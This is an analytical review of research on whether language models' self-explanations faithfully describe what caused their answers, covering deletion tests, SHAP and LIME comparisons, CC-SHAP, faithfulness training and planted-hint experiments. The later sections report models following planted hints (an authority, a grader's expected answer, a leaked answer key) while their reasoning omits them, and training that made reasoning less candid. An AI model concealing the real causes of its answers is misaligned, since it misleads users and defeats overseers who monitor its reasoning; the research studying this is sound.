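Removing a single word often didn't change ChatGPT's prediction, so the leave-one-out score was exactly zero for 82.6% of words when ChatGPT explained first and for 54.5% when it answered first. Only about three words per sentence had a nonzero score in the first case, and about eight in the second. Huang and colleagues see this as a limitation of the tests more than of ChatGPT, because people can't put a number on the effect of one word in a sentence of twenty either.

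A fifth measure shows how badly the tests worked. It compares a method's ranking of the words with the change in confidence when each word is removed alone. Leave-one-out scores are those changes, so leave-one-out should get a perfect 1. It got 0.00 in one order and −0.02 in the other. The ties that Huang and colleagues blame can't fully explain this. In an 18-word sentence with ten scores tied at zero, breaking the ties at random would still leave an average correlation above 0.7. Something else probably went wrong as well, and the measure can't be used to rank other methods if leave-one-out doesn't match itself.

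A tie is evidence that two methods are equally good only if the test could have revealed a difference. This test had coarse confidence figures, many tied ratings and only 100 sentences. LIME ran with less than 4% of its usual number of samples, which probably made its scores noisier. The test also had no random ranking to show how low a useless explanation would score. The result does support the modest conclusion that removing the words ChatGPT rated highly lowered its stated confidence about as much as removing the words LIME chose. Huang and colleagues go further than this evidence, and do so despite their own doubts about the tests, when they suggest that self-explanation could be a substitute for LIME that needs less computation. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues later compared C-LIME with two models' own rankings, C-LIME did better every time.

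### Answering without the important words

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) avoided the confidence figure. They asked models to list the most important words in a text, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". If the list is right, the model should be unable to classify the text once those words are removed.

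The test uses three separate chats so that earlier messages can't influence later answers. In the first, the model labels a review as positive, negative, neutral or unknown. In the second, it lists the important words. Software then replaces these words with redaction markers, and in the third chat the model labels the redacted review. The explanation counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the text. Madsen and colleagues used only texts the model had initially classified correctly.

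They tested five open models on film reviews and three reading tasks, and the results followed no simple rule:

- The lists from Llama 2 70B, the largest model, were faithful on only two tasks. One was deciding whether one statement follows from another. The other used simple artificial stories in which only a person and a place matter.
- On film reviews, the much smaller Mistral 7B wrote by far the most faithful lists.
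- When the models redacted the text themselves instead of listing words, Falcon 40B did best on film reviews. On the artificial stories it did worse than Falcon 7B.

On film reviews, Llama 2 did better with counterfactual explanations than with lists of words. A user couldn't have predicted from a model's size or its success on one task whether to trust its explanation on another.

This test is demanding because a model could correctly name the three most influential words in a long review and still fail if the rest of the review makes the sentiment obvious. A model could also pass by answering "unknown" to any text with many redactions. Redacting the same number of randomly chosen words would help show whether a pass depended on which words were removed.

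Madsen and colleagues also acknowledge that the prompt might have caused a failure, so they varied its wording for Llama 2 70B. They asked how "you" would classify the review, how "a human" would classify it, or what the sentiment was. They thought that "you" might make a difference if the model could predict its own behavior, but it made little difference. This is weak evidence from one model, but it is the result we would expect if the model's explanation describes how a person would judge the review.

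### Words that people would have picked

*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* allows a more direct check of that idea because it tested people's choices in the same way as the models'. Three small models, two versions of Gemma and one of Llama 3, classified 200 excerpts from film reviews and sorted 200 titles of food recalls by type of hazard, such as biological or chemical. The models then named the phrases that had most influenced their answers.

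The experimenters compared these phrases with passages that people had marked as important and with the results of three methods that use a model's internal numbers, such as how sensitive its output is to small changes in each token. On average, the models' phrases matched the human choices better than the internal methods did. The phrases agreed with some of the internal methods on the food recalls, where one word such as "salmonella" can settle the answer, but with none on the film reviews.

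The experimenters then masked the text a fifth at a time, starting with the most important tokens, and watched for the label to change. They also repeated the test starting with the least important tokens. The passages marked by people were among the most faithful explanations on both tasks. Those passages show only what people thought mattered, so they can't contain information about how Gemma or Llama works inside. A model's own explanation can therefore do well on this test just by naming what a person would name. The paper concludes that the models' explanations are faithful because they mimic human assessment.

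In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) extended the work to three tasks and to models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They again found that self-explanations largely agree with human judgment but do not fully follow the model's decision process. They describe an extracted phrase as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data, but are more hopeful about counterfactual explanations.

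The evidence that self-explanations agree with people is stronger than the evidence that they do not match the decision process. The internal methods are only approximations, and they often give high scores to punctuation, which helps a model parse a sentence but carries little sentiment. They also score every token, while the model names a phrase, so some disagreement is inevitable. A model's guess about its reasons can also be right, since a model trained on human writing may well react to "boring" for the same reason people do. The guess is most likely to fail when the model relies on something no person would, like the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

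In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) found that the words three of their four models picked from film reviews agreed fairly well with those picked by people. The agreement was about 0.5 to 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' words barely agreed with the results of attribution methods, yet here too all the explanations scored about the same when the researchers masked the words they named.

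### The objection to deletion tests

In their July 2026 opinion paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues object to deletion tests partly because models can answer from memory. They add that outputs can be random, so a change after a deletion may be due to chance. They also point out that removing even a comma can change the answer, so the effect of deleting a word may have nothing to do with its meaning. When a model writes the altered text itself, they warn, it may recognize patterns in its own writing.

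In the food-recall experiment, the smallest model always answered "biological" when the experimenters masked an entire title, even though no text was left to classify. It had already put about 30% of the titles in that class, so for these no explanation could have changed the label by the end of the test. Llama 3 pointed out that the text was missing for 83% of blank titles, but for only 19% of blank film reviews.

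Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, raise a related problem with sufficiency. Whether a few words are enough to produce an answer depends on what the rest of the input might have contained. Deletion leaves the rest blank, whereas Nguyen and colleagues have the model generate alternatives, so that the test uses inputs that are likely under the model. The explanations they tested were still generally insufficient, so deletion is not the only reason self-explanations do badly.

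Randomness is the easiest of the three problems to handle, because researchers can repeat each query and average the results. To allow for prompt sensitivity, they can compare the effect of removing the important words with that of removing random ones. Answers from memory are harder to handle. The passing results that Madsen and colleagues found are less certain, but the failures still count, because those models had listed words that were supposedly needed to determine the answer and then determined it without them.

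The objection doesn't affect several other findings, because they don't depend on deleting words. The models were less accurate when asked for explanations, and the phrases they chose resembled the ones people chose. ChatGPT's ratings differed from LIME's, but LIME gets its scores by deleting words, so this doesn't show which of them was wrong. The tie in the 2023 experiment was already weak evidence of equal faithfulness, and the objection weakens it further.

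### A clearer result with newer models

A deletion test can still separate good explanations from bad ones. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1-8B on a different task, deciding whether two database records, such as two listings for a camera, described the same thing. The models also scored how much each field or word in the records contributed to the answer.

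The researchers removed between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with the highest-scored, and plotted the models' performance on each of ten datasets. This test uses only yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't need a confidence figure. If performance collapses early, the area under the curve is small, which means the explanation found the features the model relied on. The table gives the averages for explanations that score whole fields. Lemon is a version of LIME for matching records, and CERTA scores a field by how often changing it flips the answer.

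| Model | Self-explanation, three prompts (lower is better) | Lemon | CERTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.18 to 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Both external methods clearly beat self-explanation for all three models. They have the usual advantage of searching for influential features by changing the input, and CERTA's score is especially close to what the test measures. The result shows that the 2023 tie does not hold in general, but matching records is a different task from judging a review, so it doesn't show which approach would do better on film reviews today.

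Teofili and colleagues ran every experiment five times and found little variation, so randomness can't explain the gap. The prompt did affect the scores. The researchers asked for explanations directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and with ten worked examples. Rankings from different prompts had an average correlation of about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.3 to 0.4 for Claude. Claude's scores were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong, by 0.47 on the table's scale when the prompt had no worked examples. They were therefore least reliable for finding the cause of an error. The external methods did about equally well on right and wrong answers.

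Self-explanations were still useful as a starting point. Teofili and colleagues collected the features that a model ranked highly under the three prompts and kept the most frequent ones, starting with half of the fields or five words. They then ran Lemon or CERTA on only those features. The resulting explanations were almost as faithful as those from the full methods and took as little as a tenth of the computation.

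## Stated reasons compared with SHAP and LIME scores, and training to close the gap

Instead of deleting the words that a self-explanation names, researchers can compare it directly with the scores from an attribution method. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, did this with financial tables. They gave four small open models the names and values of a case's features and asked for a probability, without any worked examples. There were three tasks:

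- whether a Polish company would go bankrupt within a year, from 20 accounting figures
- whether a borrower would repay a loan, from 21 features such as income and interest rate
- whether a finance professional in Hong Kong would fail to renew a license within a month, from 15 features such as time in the current job

The researchers then gave each model the name of one feature at a time and asked whether its impact would be positive, neutral or negative. In a second version of the prompt, they also asked for a brief rationale.

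For comparison, the researchers computed SHAP values for 250 cases per task. Each loan application took about 440 calls to the model. The software added the 21 features one at a time in four random orders, with 22 steps per order. At each step, it ran the model with five sets of typical values for the features not yet added. This comes to 110,000 calls per model for the loans and about 1.3 million for the whole study.

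A feature has a different SHAP value in each case, so the researchers needed a way to get one direction from 250 values. They correlated the feature's values with its SHAP values and counted a correlation above 0.1 as positive, below −0.1 as negative, and anything between as neutral. They did this only for numerical features, of which the loan data had 12. The table shows how often the models' replies matched the SHAP directions:

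| Model | Bankruptcy | Loan | License | Average with rationale | Average without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.0% | 66.7% | 40.0% | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0% | 58.3% | 53.3% | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.0% | 58.3% | 33.3% | 37.2% | 28.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.0% | 25.0% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.0% |

Choosing among the three replies at random would match 33% of the time, or on about 16 of the 47 features, give or take 3. With a rationale, Gemma had 27 matches, Llama 21, Mistral 16 and Qwen 14, so only Gemma was clearly better than chance.

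Asking for a rationale helped a little, by at most four features per model. The models stated the direction before the rationale, so any real improvement must come from the request, not the rationale's text.

### Beliefs about finance

AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models describe a feature's effect based on its name. Words such as "profit" and "liabilities" have strong associations in ordinary text, and a model can answer "positive" or "negative" from those associations alone, regardless of how the feature affects its predictions. Qwen and Mistral both labeled the impact of their most influential bankruptcy feature as positive, although its SHAP values fell steeply as the feature's value rose. The researchers propose replacing the names with neutral labels such as f1 and f2, but they did not test this.

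The study's design makes this cause likely, because the question about a feature contained little besides its name and the task. It included no company or borrower and no earlier prediction. The replies were therefore general statements about finance, not local explanations, and a human expert given the same question could only have answered in the same way. The mismatch still matters to anyone who asks a model how it uses income and takes the reply as a description of its behavior, but it doesn't show what the models would have said about a particular case.

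The question was also ambiguous. It asked about a feature's impact "on the classification task", and in the first task the positive class was bankruptcy. A "positive" impact could mean that the feature makes bankruptcy more likely, is good for the company, or is useful for the prediction. In the loan task, the positive class was repayment, so the first two meanings coincide. Llama and Mistral matched SHAP far more often in that task than in the bankruptcy task. But Gemma did about equally well on both tasks, and Qwen did badly on both.

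The predictions were weak too. On a measure of how often a classifier gives a random positive case a higher probability than a random negative one, Gemma averaged 0.64 and Llama 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. On the licenses, both Llama and Qwen did worse than guessing. If a model's probabilities are mostly noise, the SHAP directions will be partly noise. The correlation rule makes this worse because it assigns a direction even to features with tiny effects. But noise in minor features can't explain all of the disagreement, because the replies often disagreed with SHAP about the three most important features.

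A related study of the same loan data, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), found more agreement. It asked three models the clearer question of whether a feature would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all. It compared the replies with SHAP for only two features, the borrower's debt-to-income ratio and the lender's risk rating. Five of the six replies agreed with SHAP. The exception was Gemma's reply that a high debt-to-income ratio was bad for repayment, even though high ratios raised the chance of repayment that Gemma predicted.

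One result in the same study complicates the idea that names mislead models. All three language models lowered their estimate of repayment when the interest rate was high, as most people would expect. LightGBM, a tree-based program like XGBoost that was trained on the actual loans, raised its estimate. The language models seem to have made their predictions from general beliefs about lending. If a model also describes its behavior from those beliefs, the description will match the predictions even if it isn't based on how the model made them.

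### CC-SHAP

A better comparison would use the explanation the model wrote for the case at hand. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) introduced a measure that does this, CC-SHAP, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. It compares the parts of the input that affected the answer with the parts that affected the writing of the explanation, without interpreting what the explanation says.

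The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate the Shapley value φⱼ of each input token *j* for the model's answer, with the probability of the answer as the output.
2. Divide each value by the sum of their absolute sizes, *r*ⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|. This gives each token's share of the total effect, between −1 and 1.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the shares over its *T* tokens: *c*ⱼ = (1/*T*) · Σ *r*ⱼᵗ.
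4. Compare the two lists of shares by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the proportions are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a model labels the review "Boring, visually ok" as negative and explains, "Boring outweighs ok" (the numbers are invented):

| | "Boring" | "visually" | "ok" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for the answer | 0.45 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Shares for the answer | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
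| Shares for "Boring" in the explanation | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Shares for "outweighs" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Shares for "ok" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average shares for the explanation | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The cosine similarity between the second row and the last is 0.53. It would have been 0.94 if the explanation had been just "Boring". Yet the longer explanation is at least as good an account of the answer, because "ok" did count against "negative". Mentioning "ok" lowers the score because its presence in the review makes the answer less likely but makes "ok" in the explanation more likely.

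Parcalabescu and Frank applied the measure to 11 open models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For explanations written after the answer, average scores ranged from −0.27 to 0.26. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored higher than the versions without chat training on every task. Larger models did not consistently score higher than smaller ones.

These scores are low, but nobody knows what a faithful explanation would score. Many tokens in an explanation are there for grammar, and the parts of the input that lead a model to write "because the" may have little to do with its answer. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for judging a single model.

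Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP and all the earlier tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. On one task, the share of the same Llama 2 model's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on which earlier test was used. They consider consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations by different internal processes that happen to agree. The "ok" example also casts doubt on whether consistency is necessary, at least as CC-SHAP measures it, because an honest explanation that mentions evidence against the answer can get a mediocre score.

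### The same comparison with LIME

CC-SHAP takes about 4 minutes per example. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) replaced SHAP with LIME to make the comparison on a much larger scale. They used two Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Their collection contains more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations, five for each answer. It covers about 21,000 different questions, most of them counted once for each combination of model and attribution method. CC-SHAP would have needed two months to process that many questions for one model.

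Much of the reduction in computation comes from treating each explanation as a single output. CC-SHAP computes attributions for every token of the explanation, whereas Admoni and colleagues run LIME once on the log probability of the whole text. Each run uses 500 perturbations, so one answer and its five explanations require 3,000. They also computed attributions with layer integrated gradients, which uses the model's internal values.

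They compared the attributions in two ways. One was cosine similarity, as in CC-SHAP. The other was Spearman correlation, which considers only how the two lists rank the *m* input tokens:

1 − 6 · Σ*d*ⱼ² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

Here *d*ⱼ is the difference between token *j*'s rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. For the larger model's answers to common-sense questions, the worst of five explanations had an average Spearman correlation of 0.05 and the best had 0.32. The cosine similarities were 0.08 and 0.09. Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman correlation because it separates good explanations from bad ones more clearly.

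A wider spread is an advantage only if it reflects real differences between explanations. LIME's scores vary between runs, and Spearman correlation gives the order of two negligible tokens as much weight as the order of two important ones. If a prompt had 60 tokens and the explanations ranked them at random, the highest and lowest correlations among five explanations would differ by about 0.30. The actual gap was 0.27, so much of it may be noise.

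Admoni and colleagues also found that LIME and integrated gradients agreed on which of five explanations best matched the answer about 20% of the time, and that the two methods' top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings would agree just as often, though the paper describes this as moderate agreement. A high rank from one method therefore doesn't make a high rank from the other more likely.

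### Training on the best-matching explanations

Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to write explanations that match their answers. For each question, they took the explanations with the highest and lowest Spearman correlation as a pair. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model so that the preferred text becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The table gives the Spearman correlations based on LIME, before and after training, when the same model wrote the answers and the explanations:

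| Questions | Model | Average of five, before | After | Worst of five, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Llama 8B | 0.182 | 0.206 | 0.050 | 0.079 |
| Common sense | Llama 3B | 0.225 | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.129 |
| School science | Llama 8B | 0.120 | 0.149 | −0.019 | 0.018 |
| School science | Llama 3B | 0.207 | 0.232 | 0.080 | 0.115 |

The gains are consistent but small. Admoni and colleagues report them as percentages, which makes them look larger. They call the change from −0.019 to 0.018 a 92.6% improvement, but a percentage has no clear meaning when a score changes sign. Accuracy hardly changed. The contrast between good and bad explanations was essential, since training the larger model only on the best ones lowered its average on the common-sense questions from 0.182 to 0.107.

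The models made similar gains on question sets that were not used in training, but the gains did not carry over when the researchers switched attribution methods. Models trained with integrated gradients improved when scored with integrated gradients, but their LIME scores barely changed. In a smaller check with a Qwen model, the worst of five scores went from 0.1083 to 0.1087, and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232.

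The models may have learned a length or style of wording that suits one attribution method. Admoni and colleagues argue that training did not exploit quirks of the method, because cosine similarity also rose even though they had not trained for it. But they computed cosine similarity from the same attributions, so exploiting a quirk could have raised it too. If the explanations had become more accurate about what caused the answers, scores under the other attribution method should also have improved at least somewhat.

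### Training on measured effects

Other researchers train models to report the result of an experiment on the input. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used leave-one-out to find the most influential word in each of many short texts. They trained two Llama 2-based Tulu models to give that word when asked for the most important one. An explanation passed their test if replacing the word the model named with a redaction marker changed the model's label.

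On tweets, the smaller model's pass rate rose from 12% to 30% and the larger model's from 14% to 26%. In most tweets no single word can change the label, so even the words that leave-one-out had chosen for the training data passed only 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The trained models came close to these results without the extra queries that leave-one-out needs. On news articles, however, the smaller model's rate fell from 25% to 20% after training.

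The training also carried over to explanations of several words and to other forms of explanation. For example, a model that had learned to name influential words became better at rewriting a text to get a different label. Training on the correct labels without explanations did not have this benefit. This is the most direct evidence that a model can learn to predict which words affect its own output, although the test and the training data rely on the same kind of deletion.

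In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates text and training reinforces whatever earns a reward. They inserted either a random word or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question. The model then answered and explained its answer. The explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

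Half of the insertions had changed the answer, so mentioning all of them or none of them would not have worked. The researchers measured success by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. If explanations mentioned half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.66 would mean that they were right about 83% of them.

| Insertion | Model | Familiar tasks, before | After | New tasks, before | After |
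|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Hint | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

All the correlations rose on familiar tasks, but on new tasks only the training with hints had a substantial effect. Learning about one kind of insertion did little for the other. The largest carry-over was for Llama, which reached 0.18 on random words after training on hints. (The paper's discussion describes this result the other way round, as carry-over from random words to hints, but its table of results does not support that.)

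Training may have succeeded with hints because the hints always suggested a wrong answer, which a model would seldom give without the hint. The model could therefore learn to mention the teacher whenever its answer agreed with the teacher's, without any information about what had influenced that answer. No such rule works for random words, which may be why training on them didn't carry over to new tasks.

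Another weakness, which Cheah and colleagues point out, is that they labeled the influential insertions before training and did not update the labels as the model changed. The correlation may therefore have risen partly because the model's answers shifted toward the old labels.

### Telling influence from agreement

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, October 2026) addressed the problem of agreement directly. Its models had to end each response with a line naming the supplied information that the answer relied on, or "none". This information could be a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer, and it could be right or wrong.

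To test whether the suggestion had influenced the model's answer, the researchers removed it and had the model answer the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the original answer followed it and at most one of the new answers did. They counted it as not influential if the original answer hadn't followed it or if at least three of the new answers matched it. They discarded the remaining cases. They then corrected the last line of each response to fit the result, left the reasoning and answer unchanged, and trained the model on the corrected responses.

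Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often it credits influential information, and how often it correctly leaves other information uncredited. Random guessing would score 0.50. Training raised the scores of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Eleven leading commercial and open models without this training scored 0.50–0.66 in tests with user suggestions.

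A rule that credits a suggestion with influencing the answer whenever the two agree would have scored between 0.76 and 0.89 overall. But this rule doesn't separate answers the model adopted because of the suggestion from those it would have given anyway. The trained models made this distinction better than chance, even when every answer agreed with the suggestion. They still got about one response in six wrong, mostly by treating agreement as influence.

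Models trained only on user suggestions got worse at crediting other sources. Teaching a model to acknowledge a suggestion in its reasoning had no effect on the final line, which stayed at chance. It also stayed at chance when Zhou and colleagues tried the reward that Cheah and colleagues had used, though they left out parts of the original method.

### The same words for different reasons

An explanation can depend on the same words as the answer and still be false. Suppose a model labels the review "This Oscar winner runs three hours" as positive because the word "Oscar" usually appears in favorable reviews. It then explains that the reviewer thinks the film deserved its award. The answer and the explanation both depend on "Oscar", so CC-SHAP and its LIME variant would give a high score. Redacting "Oscar" would change the label, so the explanation would also pass a deletion test. But the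 reviewer never said the film deserved its award, and the explanation omits the association that produced the label.

The responses that Cheah and colleagues print show that this can happen in training. One question describes someone named Remy who is in a hurry to give directions, and asks what Remy will do next. Llama chose "give directions in an organized fashion", but switched to another answer when the researchers inserted the odd word "tutorially" before "organized". After training, its explanation mentioned in passing that Remy would not worry about being organized in a "tutorially" fashion. The explanation earned the full reward, although nothing in it indicated that the word had changed the answer.

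The opposite error also occurred. In another question, Qwen changed its answer from "yes" to "maybe" when the word "smilingly" was inserted. Before training, it gave a sensible explanation, that the original description did not mention smiling, but got no reward because it had written "smiling" instead of "smilingly". After training on hints, it gave almost the same explanation with the exact word and got the reward. Some of the measured improvement may therefore be a change in wording.

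In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the final line of the training text is harder to get right by chance. When a suggestion influenced the answer, this line states that the model would not have given that answer without it. A user can test this claim by removing the suggestion and asking again. The line doesn't explain why the suggestion was persuasive or what else the answer depended on.

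## Explanations checked against a known cause

SHAP and LIME scores are estimates, so when a model's explanation of its answer disagrees with them, either may be wrong. Two other kinds of experiment compare the model's explanation with a cause that researchers know better. In one, researchers plant a hint in a question and see whether it changes the model's answer. In the other, they trace part of the computation inside the model.

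### Hints that change the answer

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) established the method of planting hints. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these hints included attributing an answer to an authority and putting the answers in a telltale pattern of positions. The hints shifted the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning did not mention the hints.

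In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the method to models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1's acknowledged 39%.

Young extended the test to 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered the question first on its own, then with a hint pointing to a wrong option. Suppose a model chooses B at first, but chooses D when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. Nothing else has changed, so the hint caused the switch, and a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention it.

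The five text hints changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning had relied on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Hint acknowledged, by the second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
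| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate by one procedure and the highest by the other. The word search counts any reasoning that states the professor's belief, while Claude had to judge whether the answer depended on it. The measured rate of acknowledging a hint therefore depends on the procedure, even for the same responses.

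Rates also varied between models. The table shows eight models, and the other four had rates between 56% and 63%. The last two columns come from a simple search for words connected with the hint.

| Model | Hint acknowledged in the reasoning, by Claude's judgment | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
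| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is almost twice the previous year's figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous, and the model itself may have changed. A model's size was only weakly related to its rate.

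The gap between the reasoning and the final answer matters to users of products that hide the reasoning. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Nobody in this experiment asked the models "why?" after they had answered, so the rates don't show what they would have replied.

Young ran each version of a question only once. A model that is unsure of its answer can change it by chance, and will sometimes switch to the hinted option. In those cases, reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is accurate, but the test counts it as unfaithful.

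### The same test on newer models

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, reduced this problem in two ways. They tested each model on 60 science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. They also measured how often it chose the wrong option without a hint, and subtracted that rate. The 11 models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

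The simple hint was a metadata tag containing a wrong answer. Every model followed it more often than chance would explain, and much of this went unmentioned in the reasoning. After the subtraction, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. The models that followed the hint most often were not the ones that most often left it out of their reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash followed it most often but ranked in the middle for leaving it out.

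Other hints required a calculation. One gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the hinted option is C. Most models rarely followed such a hint without showing the calculation in their reasoning. GPT-5.5's figure fell from 38 points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often, but its reasoning almost always showed it.

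This is good news for people who read a model's reasoning to catch complicated misbehavior, but it is less reassuring about simple causes. The word "greyish" changed Qwen's answer about the man sweeping the ground without requiring any calculation, so the explanation did not have to mention it.

Dhoot and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 at several stages of its training. After the stage in which it learned to imitate example responses, it followed the simple hint in 19% of attempts. In its reasoning, it often described the conflict, writing for example that its own calculation gave C but the metadata gave B, so it would go with B. After further training on preferred responses, it followed the hint in 15% of attempts, but it more often reinterpreted the question until its own derivation produced the hinted answer. Among the attempts in which it followed the hint, the share whose reasoning didn't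 acknowledge the hint rose from 43% to 57%. These results come from one family of models, but they suggest that training can make a model harder to mislead while also making its explanations less candid.

Hints can also be less obvious than a tag beside the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views, before asking questions like how to vote on resettling refugees. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an inbox search.

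All 15 models were less likely to state a decision to tailor the answer when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 were also less likely to state such a decision when the evidence was raw material. Instructing the models to credit their sources narrowed a related gap for seven models and widened it for four.

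Some of these omissions may have occurred because the evidence didn't affect the answer. Each scenario came in two versions, with evidence for opposite preferences, and the answers matched the evidence only 43% to 58% of the time. A model that ignored the evidence and always took the same side would match it half the time. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the evidence, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Answers also matched less often when the evidence came from a tool, so a larger share of those matches may have been coincidental.

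### Whether an omission is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise the more basic objection that an explanation in words always omits something, because it has to compress a computation spread across an enormous number of internal values. An explanation that leaves out the hint might therefore be incomplete without being false.

Researchers planted hints for three small models and found that the usual test, which checks whether an explanation mentions the hint, labeled at least 80% of the explanations unfaithful. They replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it never mentioned the hint. They also generated many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's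 suggested answer, Gemma had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor in at least one of 16 explanations, while the other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was a metadata tag or visual marker, generating more explanations hardly increased the chance that any of them mentioned it.

The result for Gemma is weaker than it sounds. If each explanation had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 explanations would do so 89% of the time, but a user normally reads only one.

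Siegel and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness, which the three-dots test measures, from explanatory faithfulness, which someone needs if they want to know why the model chose D. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an explanation can omit many influences and still be honest. But the experiment includes only answers that changed when the hint appeared, so an explanation that omits the hint omits the one factor known to have made the difference.

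### One cause at a time, and fewer cases

A hint test can find only the cause that the researchers planted. An explanation passes if it credits the hint, even if every other reason it gives is wrong, and a question without a planted hint can't be tested. A hint about a professor would not have revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" in the headers. LIME found this without anyone having to suspect the headers first, because it scored every word in the post.

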